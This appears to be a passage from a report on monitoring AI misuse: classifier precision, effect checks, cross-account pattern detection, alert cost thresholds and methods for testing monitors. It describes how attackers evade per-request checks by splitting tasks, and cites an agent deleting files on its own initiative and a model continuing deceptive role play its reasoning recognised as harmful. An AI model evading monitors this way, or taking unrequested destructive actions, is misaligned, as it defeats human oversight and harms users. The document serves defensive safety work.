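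Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The account closures are therefore easier to defend as enforcement of Anthropic's access rules than as detection of weapons research. Counting them as confirmed biological misuse would overstate the classifier's precision.

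The bans also had limited effect. The operator of the chikungunya platform regained access within days, and Claude later gave editorial help with documents from the same research. Anthropic concludes that it can safely offer its most advanced biological capabilities only through programmes for trusted users.

### Effects that nobody can read

Text can look harmless because it leaves out the important detail, as the progress reports in the fifth case do. An exchange classifier can counter some disguises by reading the reply together with the request, but it can't recover a detail that is missing from both.

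A safer check would have three results: harmful, harmless and unclear. The provider would dismiss a flag only if it found positive evidence that the outcome was harmless. The administrator's test run provided such evidence, because the original files were intact and a downloaded copy decrypted correctly. If the check found no evidence either way, the flag would stand, much as ATLANTIDES raised an alert when a server failed to respond.

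How much a missing effect should change the odds of misuse depends on how often effects are missing for true flags and for false ones. When people copy code out of a chat window, the provider usually can't follow it, whether they are harmless or not, so a missing effect doesn't change the classifier's estimate of the odds. A missing log on a computer that normally keeps one can change them. If logs were missing for 30% of true flags and 3% of false ones, for example, a missing log would multiply the odds of misuse by ten.

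Keeping every unclear flag can greatly reduce precision. In the earlier example, where 30% of flags were unclear, precision fell from about 25% to 5%. The provider can reduce the harm from false positives by giving unclear flags a mild consequence, such as fallback, and reserving bans for cases with stronger evidence.

### Tasks in harmless pieces

A check that looks at one request at a time can miss a harmful project if each request is harmless on its own. Anthropic describes a Russian buyer who used Claude to obtain goods with both military and civilian uses, apparently for customers that included the defence industry. His requests about price quotes, tender documents and suppliers each looked mundane. But he also had Claude write briefings for his director that openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. A reviewer checking any one price quote would have cleared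 it unless they had also read the briefings.

A group in Yemen that was developing guided weapons also divided its work so that no single session revealed the full purpose. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. These are the company's own accounts of cases it found, so they don't show how often divided tasks succeed unnoticed. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* calls Anthropic's detection and disruption of misuse the most encouraging part of the company's report, but the report could not include misuse that the company had missed.

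The remedy is to examine many requests together. Anthropic did this when it studied the 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse and summarized each one. It found that high-risk users now stood out for how they coordinated the work rather than for their technical skill. A single request would seldom reveal that coordination.

Weak evidence can add up across requests. Suppose an attacker is 1.5 times as likely as a harmless user to send each of ten requests. One such request is very weak evidence of misuse, but ten independent ones multiply the odds by 1.5<sup>10</sup>, or about 58. If one user in 10,000 is an attacker, a user who sends all ten has about a 1 in 174 chance of being one, which may justify a closer look but hardly a ban.

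The requests are rarely independent, though. A student on a network security course might ask all ten questions because they are in the same assignment. After the first two or three, the rest add little evidence, and a monitor that kept multiplying would greatly overestimate the chance of misuse. The provider has to estimate how often whole patterns of requests occur among harmless users instead of combining scores for single requests.

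The check also has to link related requests. The Iranian group used free accounts across 16 organisations, each with one operator, so checking one account at a time would have covered only part of the evidence. But linking accounts can also include harmless work. Anthropic connected nine accounts to a Russian team developing attack drones, and eight of them had been used only for ordinary freelance work.

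The opposite mistake is to treat several people as one. In another biology case, one account resold access to more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One of them drafted a complete grant application for poxvirus research in about an hour. A monitor could combine that application with another customer's chemistry questions and infer a plan that none of the customers had.

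### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that analysing each request and then discarding it is not enough, because the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks across several sessions and accounts. Businesses that didn't want Anthropic to keep their data could previously choose zero data retention, which worked this way. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which entered public beta on 23 November 2026, is meant for these businesses and monitors patterns across requests.

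Under the new system, the customer keeps prompts and replies for 30 days in its own cloud storage and holds the encryption keys. According to Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, Anthropic's software scans this data occasionally, for 15 minutes at a time. If it finds signs of misuse, it creates a "Safety Case" listing the type of harm, the case's status and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts. The customer's security team reviews those transcripts and reports back to Anthropic, as Abdullahi explains in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*. Anthropic also receives an alert but can't open the conversations.

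The arrangement gives the review to people who may know whether an activity was authorized. If an agent scans a bank's servers, the bank's security team can find out whether the bank had ordered a penetration test that week, while Anthropic would have to ask. The customer also has a strong interest in finding misuse of a stolen access key. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that requests made with such a key look ordinary when viewed one at a time. In one case in Anthropic's September report, attackers used a stolen key for about three weeks.

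The review is less reliable if the customer is misusing the model, because the people who judge the alert may be involved. The users of the chikungunya platform reached Claude partly through companies that had zero data retention. Anthropic limits the new system to eligible organisations, but the quality of the review still depends on the customer's honesty and staffing.

It is also unclear how reviewers will read the evidence. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that a Safety Case contains no prompts or replies. According to *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (Exame, 2026), the customer's own team can't directly read the stored safety records either. Reviewers may therefore need separate logs of the same conversations.

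Abdullahi also lists several things the system doesn't cover, including uploaded files, the session data of agents that Anthropic hosts, and the isolated environments where Claude runs code. These can hold some of the best evidence of what an agent did. As of September, Anthropic had not said how long a period its monitoring covers at once, so outsiders can't judge how well it would detect misuse that unfolds slowly.

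Anthropic's September announcement and the reports on the beta by Abdullahi, Metz and Help Net Security give no accuracy figures, so the share of Safety Cases that are false and the share of misuse that the system misses are both unknown. Anthropic says human review helps to clear false positives, which is plausible, but the customer's staff still have to investigate each one.

### Harm outside the conversation

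Some misuse causes harm outside the provider's records. Anthropic describes a Chinese company that used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on dating apps. Over two weeks in April 2026, the personas exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people. The company advertised the apps as fully human and sold users the coins they needed to keep chatting. Each exchange read like ordinary role play and showed neither the payments nor the deception.

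Even a careful check of the replies would probably have cleared most of these conversations. In a few of those Anthropic sampled, the model's internal reasoning identified the harm, including when someone disclosed a serious illness, but the reply stayed in character. A check that also included the reasoning would therefore have had better evidence. The scale of the operation would also have been much easier to recognise across thousands of personas than in one chat.

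In other cases, the harm continues after the provider acts. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. The finished platform runs on local computers with other AI models, so Anthropic's ban on the account interrupted the consultant's design work but had no effect on the surveillance.

A provider can't wait for evidence of harm in such cases, so it has to judge what the finished product would probably do. It should also be willing to reconsider a dismissed flag, because a user's later requests sometimes supply the missing evidence. The group in Yemen test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to ask what had gone wrong. If the provider had dismissed an earlier request for control software as work on a hobby drone, this later request would have been a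 reason to reconsider.

### Damage before the check finishes

The best evidence of misuse can arrive after the damage is done. Suspected members of ShinyHunters, a data-theft and extortion group, used Claude in several break-ins. In one, they went from first access to bulk data theft within hours. In another, they went from a single stolen access token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Customers of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards have seven days to respond to a Safety Case. A security team can respond sooner, but the time limit is better suited to investigating a long campaign than to stopping a fast attack.

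For fast attacks, the provider can impose a temporary restriction as soon as an exchange is flagged, then use the check to decide whether to lift it. The provider might pause an agent before an action that can't be undone, or switch the user to a weaker model until the check finishes. A harmless user would then lose some time rather than their account. If the check takes two minutes, the invented classifier's 5,000 false flags per million exchanges would make users wait about 167 hours in total, but no more than two minutes per flag.

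The check doesn't work for a project that becomes suspicious only after three weeks, because nothing is flagged when the project begins. The provider needs both a quick check on single actions and slower monitoring of whole accounts.

### When is a false alert worth the cost?

Even with these remedies, an effect check will dismiss some real misuse. Whether a provider should accept that depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let *C*<sub>m</sub> be the cost of missing a case of misuse and *C*<sub>f</sub> the cost of a false alert. Let *p* be the probability that a flag is correct, given all the evidence so far. Ignoring the flag has an expected cost of *p* × *C*<sub>m</sub>, and raising an alert has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*<sub>f</sub>. The provider should raise the alert if the first is larger, which is the case when:

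*p* > *C*<sub>f</sub> / (*C*<sub>f</sub> + *C*<sub>m</sub>)

Suppose a false alert moves a harmless user to a weaker model for one reply, and count that as a loss of 1 unit. Missing a mild harm, such as a batch of spam, is a loss of 20 units, and missing a catastrophic one, such as real help with a biological weapon, is a loss of 1,000,000. In a million exchanges, the mild harm occurs 100 times and the catastrophic one once. The classifier and the check are the same as before, with a recall of 95%, a false-positive rate of 0.5%, *s* = 0.9 and *g* = 0.05. The table gives the expected loss per million exchanges from missed misuse and false alerts combined.

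| Policy | Mild harm | Catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|
| No alerts | 2,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Alert on every flag | 5,100 | 55,000 |
| Alert only if the check confirms the flag | 540 | 145,250 |

For the mild harm, the provider should raise an alert only if the flag has at least a 4.8% chance of being correct. A flag from the classifier alone has a 1.9% chance, so acting on every flag costs more than ignoring them all. A confirmed flag has a 25% chance, so the classifier is worth using with the check. The check reduces the total cost by almost 90% compared with acting on every flag.

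The threshold for alerting on the catastrophic harm is about one in a million. After the check has dismissed a flag, the chance that the flag was correct is still about one in 50,000, or 20 times the threshold, so the provider should keep the alert. Dropping every such alert would save 4,750 units in false alerts but add 95,000 in expected harm. It would be worthwhile only if the check confirmed more than 99.5% of true flags, and a provider that has hardly ever encountered the harm would struggle to demonstrate that.

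An effect check can still help with catastrophic harms when the provider is considering a more severe response. If wrongly banning someone does 10,000 units of harm, a ban is justified only when the flag has at least about a 1% chance of being correct. A flag from the classifier alone has about a 0.02% chance, and one confirmed by the effect check has about a 0.34% chance. The provider could justify switching to a weaker model on the classifier's flag alone, but even a confirmed flag would not justify a ban without further evidence.

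These results depend heavily on *C*<sub>m</sub>, which should include only the harm that the provider's action would prevent. The chikungunya platform used another company's model for requests that Claude would refuse, so blocking the platform at Anthropic may have prevented less harm than the subject suggests. Very large estimates of *C*<sub>m</sub> also lead to absurd results. If it were 100 million units, even requests that the classifier had not flagged would exceed the threshold, and the rule would require the provider to block everyone.

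## How can the check be tested?

The calculations so far used invented values for *s*, the share of true flags that a check confirms, and *g*, the share of false flags that it confirms. A provider could measure both on its own traffic. It should also compare the check with the simpler option of raising the classifier's threshold.

### One set of flags, three systems

To test the check, the provider collects every request that the classifier flagged in a fixed period, such as a month. It lets the model answer these requests, either in a sandbox (an isolated copy of the user's system) or in shadow operation, where a safeguard scores live traffic without acting on it. The provider records the replies, tool calls and changed files. Reviewers then label each case as misuse or harmless without knowing the classifier's score or the check's verdict. The provider then works out which flags would have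 become alerts under three systems: the classifier alone, the classifier with the effect check, and the classifier with a stricter threshold.

All three systems should judge the same recorded runs, because a model may answer the same request differently the second time. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026), which tests safeguards for agents that manage computer infrastructure, replays the same proposed actions under different policies. It also uses paired scenarios to test whether a change in the surroundings alone makes an action invalid. A provider could build similar pairs from the office backup script by changing only who owns the server that receives the documents. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026), an audit of intrusion-detection research, warns that matching random seeds don't prove that two systems received identical inputs, so storing the inputs themselves is safer.

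The experiment should include the stricter threshold because any method that discards flags will remove some false ones. For a fair comparison, the systems must have equal recall. In the earlier invented example, the check lowered recall from 95% to 85.5%, and a stricter threshold could lower it by the same amount. To estimate how many false alerts that threshold would leave, suppose the scores of misuse and harmless requests follow two bell curves of the same width. The table gives the results per million exchanges.

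| System | Misuse caught | False alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 95 | 5,000 |
| Stricter threshold | 85.5 | About 780 |
| Better check, *g* = 0.05 | 85.5 | 250 |
| Weaker check, *g* = 0.5 | 85.5 | 2,500 |

The better check leaves 95% fewer false alerts than the classifier alone, but only about two thirds fewer than the stricter threshold. The weaker check halves the classifier's false alerts, but it is still a waste of effort because the stricter threshold leaves less than a third as many as the check does.

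Real scores may not follow bell curves, so the provider has to measure the effect of each threshold. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors that look for jailbreaks in a model's internal computations. Against one type of jailbreak, a detector's recall rose from 11% to 100% as its false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. When recall changes this sharply, two systems with nearly the same threshold can appear to perform very differently.

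Published results often don't show how the first step alone would perform with a stricter threshold. For instance, the second step of Claude Code's monitor cut false positives sharply but raised misses to 17%. Anthropic doesn't report how many false positives the quick first step would produce if its threshold were set to miss 17% too, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the second step's slower reasoning.

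This comparison doesn't require the provider to know how much misuse the classifier missed. All three systems select from the same flags, so any two that keep the same number of true flags have the same recall. The provider could also compare the systems at matched false-alarm rates, as *CURA* (2026) does with alarms for computer-using agents.

### When a block prevents the outcome

Blocked requests have no effects to record, but leaving them out would bias the experiment because they probably include the most alarming requests. For mild categories, the provider could let a random 2% of flagged requests through and count each one as 50 requests. For biological weapons, it would have to generate the reply in a sandbox and withhold it from the user.

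Running a new classifier in shadow mode avoids the problem, as long as the existing safeguards don't block the same requests. Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system this way throughout December 2025. They measured how often it would have refused a request, but testing an effect check would also need labels and records of what the requests led to.

A sandbox run ends before the real user would have given further instructions. In the office example, the thief told the agent to change the upload address only after it had read the files. A program could simulate the user, but the test would then depend on the provider's guess about what a thief would do next.

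The experiment should also record when each alert arrives. An alert that comes after the documents have left the office is correct but doesn't protect them. *RESCUE* (2026), a study of monitors for robots, therefore estimates whether acting on an alarm would have been worthwhile. It estimated that acting on one monitor's alarms would not have been, even though the monitor's false-alarm rate was only 2.3%.

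### Intent, content and outcome

A single label of "misuse" combines three judgements that can disagree.

| Case | User's intent | Content provided | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator repairs a backup | Harmless | Could also serve a thief | Working backup |
| Firewall stops a thief's upload | Harmful | Harmful | No data lost |
| Model refuses a thief | Harmful | Harmless | Nothing happens |
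| Agent deletes files on its own initiative | Harmless | Harmful command | Data lost |

If reviewers record the three separately, the provider can calculate results both under a rule that prohibits attempts and under one that covers only damage, without relabelling.

Anthropic had a model grade Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. The model scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of the harm and, separately, for how explicitly the user had requested it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure the rate of harm in ordinary use.

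Labels can also make the check look more accurate than it is. If reviewers infer a user's intent from changed files, and the check examines the same files, the two will tend to agree even when both are wrong. Some reviewers should therefore judge intent from evidence that the check lacks, such as a company's confirmation that it ordered a penetration test. *BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) similarly uses outside sources, such as independent lists of cancer genes, to score the judgements of a program that screens plans for editing human genomes.

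Using a language model as the reviewer saves time but can change the result. Tehabsim and colleagues checked 40 replies that an automated judge had labelled harmful, and only 3 met their stricter standard, which required a reply to give actionable help. Human reviewers also disagree, as the two in Mishra and colleagues' study did about which exchanges were harmful.

Small labelling errors matter a great deal when misuse is rare. Suppose reviewers recognise all 95 true flags in the invented example but mislabel 1% of the 5,000 false flags as misuse. They would count 145 cases of misuse, about a third of them harmless. The better check would confirm about 88 of the 145, so its *s* would appear to be 61% instead of 90%. A second reviewer should therefore examine every case labelled as misuse and a sample of the others.

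A program could reduce the work by suggesting which flags are probably false. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) finds that between 39.4% and 57.9% of alarms from common agent monitors concerned safe runs. Its method learns from runs that the monitor confidently accepted as safe, then searches for safe runs among the alarms. But the runs a monitor accepts may differ from the safe runs it wrongly flags, so people should still make the final judgement in a test.

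### What about misuse that nobody flagged?

If reviewers read only flagged cases, they never find the classifier's misses, and its recall appears to be 100%. Medical researchers call this partial verification bias, because only some patients receive the definitive test. Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, propose a remedy for programs that search health records for a disease. Reviewers check every patient the program flags and a random sample of the rest. The estimate of recall is then:

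recall = *a* / (*a* + *c* × *U*/*m*)

Here *a* is the number of true flags, *U* is the number of unflagged cases, *m* is the number of unflagged cases that reviewers sampled, and *c* is the number of misses they found. Each miss in the sample represents *U*/*m* misses among all unflagged cases.

AI misuse may be too rare for a simple random sample to give a reliable estimate of recall. The invented classifier has a true recall of 95% and leaves 994,905 exchanges unflagged, only 5 of which are misuse. If reviewers read a random 10,000 of these, they have about a 95% chance of finding no misuse and estimating recall at 100%. If they find one case, they would scale it up to 99.5 misses and estimate recall at only 49%.

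Tang and colleagues therefore suggest a second phase in which reviewers use the first phase's results to sample more heavily from groups where doing so is likely to improve precision. In simulations, this helped when misses were concentrated in certain groups but made little difference when the risk scores were uninformative. An AI provider could sample more heavily from exchanges that scored just below the threshold. This would still miss well-disguised attacks with very low scores, so the provider should also plant staged attacks in the traffic and count how many the classifier flags.

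Reviewing only the unflagged accounts that drew complaints wouldn't solve the problem. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2025) treats unreviewed cases as missing data, and the right correction depends on why they are missing. Complaints are more likely when misuse causes visible harm, so reviewers would seldom find misuse that harmed nobody or that the victims never noticed.

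### From test sets to live traffic

Tehabsim and colleagues set detectors to flag 5% of the harmless prompts in Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then applied the same thresholds to WildChat, a collection of prompts from real chatbot users. The detectors flagged more than 5% of the harmless WildChat prompts in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model. One detector flagged between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on which model it monitored.

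Setting the threshold on real prompts brought false positives back to about 5% but reduced recall. For one model, average recall across twelve types of jailbreak fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. Reporting the 96.5% recall alongside the 5% false-positive rate would overstate the detector's performance, because the two figures come from different thresholds. At a false-positive target of 1%, none of the detectors that read internal signals had an average recall above 41.6%.

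Changes in format can also cause false alarms. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, one detector flagged 91.8% of harmless inputs when they had a prefix that resembled an instruction, and 71.9% when they were wrapped in JSON, a common data format. Thresholds can also fail when the monitored agent changes. *CURA* reports that its false-alarm rate tripled with the same threshold on agents that used a frontier model for planning.

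The provider should therefore set thresholds on one period of its own traffic, measure results on a later one, and repeat the test after replacing the main model. It can still use difficult public cases, but should report those results separately. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, the harsher outside test of Claude Code's monitor, used tasks designed to leave the permitted scope or risk unclear. Such tasks are good for finding weaknesses, but the resulting miss rate doesn't apply to routine programming.

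### Errors per request and per session

An agent may take hundreds of actions in one session, so even a low error rate per action can affect many sessions. If a monitor wrongly blocks a share *q* of harmless actions and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful block in *n* harmless actions is 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Checked actions in a session | *q* = 0.05% | *q* = 0.4% |
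|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 1.0% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 4.9% | 33% |
| 500 | 22% | 87% |

Mistakes tend to cluster in certain sessions, so fewer sessions would contain a mistake than the table shows. The provider has to count affected sessions directly.

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) shows how many false positives repeated decisions can produce. Its monitors judged a model's reasoning one step at a time and flagged the whole record if they objected to any step. The share of sound records flagged ranged from 3.3% with Fable 5 as the monitor to 82.2% with a smaller DeepSeek model.

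The right unit for counting false positives also depends on their effect. In Claude Code, a block usually leads to one retry, but three blocks in a row or twenty in a session make the system fall back to manual approval. A provider with a similar rule should report both how many actions it wrongly blocks and how many harmless sessions reach the limit. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, included a block, but that figure doesn't separate wrongful blocks from justified ones.

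### How many cases are enough?

A test with no false positives doesn't prove that the rate is zero. If a system makes no mistakes on *n* independent harmless cases, the upper 95% confidence limit on its false-positive rate is:

1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

A test with no false positives puts an upper limit on the true false positive rate. For the 50 legitimate actions in Fokou's test, that limit is 5.8%. If the true rate were that high, a test of the same size would still have no false positives 5% of the time.

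To support a claim that the false positive rate is below 0.05%, a provider would need 5,990 harmless cases with no false positives. With one false positive, it would need about 9,500 cases. A system whose true rate is exactly 0.05% would produce about three false positives in 5,990 cases, so it would usually fail the test. To measure a rate of about 0.05% to within a fifth of its value, a provider would need roughly 192,000 cases. Because nearly all unflagged traffic is harmless, reviewers would need to label only the hundred or so cases that the system flagged.

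The formula assumes that cases are independent. Ali and colleagues found that BioFirewall refused none of 288 legitimate plans, which gives an upper limit of 1.03%. But the plans came from only three templates, and 280 of them shared one template and differed only in the name of a gene. When Ali and colleagues counted each template as one case, the limit rose to 63.2%. Similarly, 300 nightly runs of one company's backup script are closer to one case than to 300, so a provider should calculate its uncertainty by account or organisation.

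Recall is harder to measure because real misuse is scarce. The 17% miss rate for Claude Code's monitor comes from 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. To measure an *s* of 0.9 to within three percentage points, a provider needs about 384 true flags. The invented classifier would have to screen about four million exchanges to produce that many. If the misuse occurred only once in a million exchanges, the classifier would have to screen about 400 million, and the provider would have to rely mainly on staged attacks.

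Testing every system on the same cases makes better use of scarce data, because the provider can count the cases on which two systems disagree. In Anthropic's study of approval prompts, auto mode blocked 800 dangerous commands that people approved, while people blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. An effect check and a stricter threshold would probably disagree less often, so a test would need more cases to show which is better.

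### When the judge refuses

A language model that serves as the effect check may refuse to examine dangerous material, and how a provider counts these refusals can greatly change the test result. Ali and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to screen 100 harmless stand-ins for toxins, which it should have flagged, and 100 ordinary protein sequences. It gave a verdict on only 43 of the stand-ins and 63 of the ordinary sequences, and refused the other 94. The table shows its results under three ways of counting.

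| Treatment of refusals | Toxin stand-ins flagged | Ordinary sequences flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded | 2 of 43 (5%) | 0 of 63 (0%) |
| Counted as flags | 59 of 100 (59%) | 37 of 100 (37%) |
| Counted as clearances | 2 of 100 (2%) | 0 of 100 (0%) |

Sonnet 5's false-positive rate is zero if refusals are excluded, but that covers only the sequences it screened. Counting refusals as flags greatly increases both the share of toxins it catches and the share of harmless researchers' requests it wrongly flags. It refused more of the toxin stand-ins than the harmless sequences, so a refusal is some evidence of danger. A provider should count refusals according to how its system would handle them in practice, and publish them separately so that others can recalculate the rates.

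### What a credible report should publish

Current reports often omit even basic figures. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) compares six published defences and finds a usable false-positive rate for only three of them. A report on an effect check should include:

- the number of flagged requests, sessions and accounts, the dates, and the separate traffic used to set thresholds
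- correct and false alerts for the classifier alone, the effect check and a stricter threshold with the same recall as the check, with confidence intervals
- the evidence reviewers used for intent, content and outcome, and how often they agreed
- how reviewers sampled unflagged traffic, and how many misses they found
- false-positive rates per request and per session, separately for ordinary and difficult harmless cases
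- how many cases had no outcome, an unclear result or a refusal, and how the system treated them
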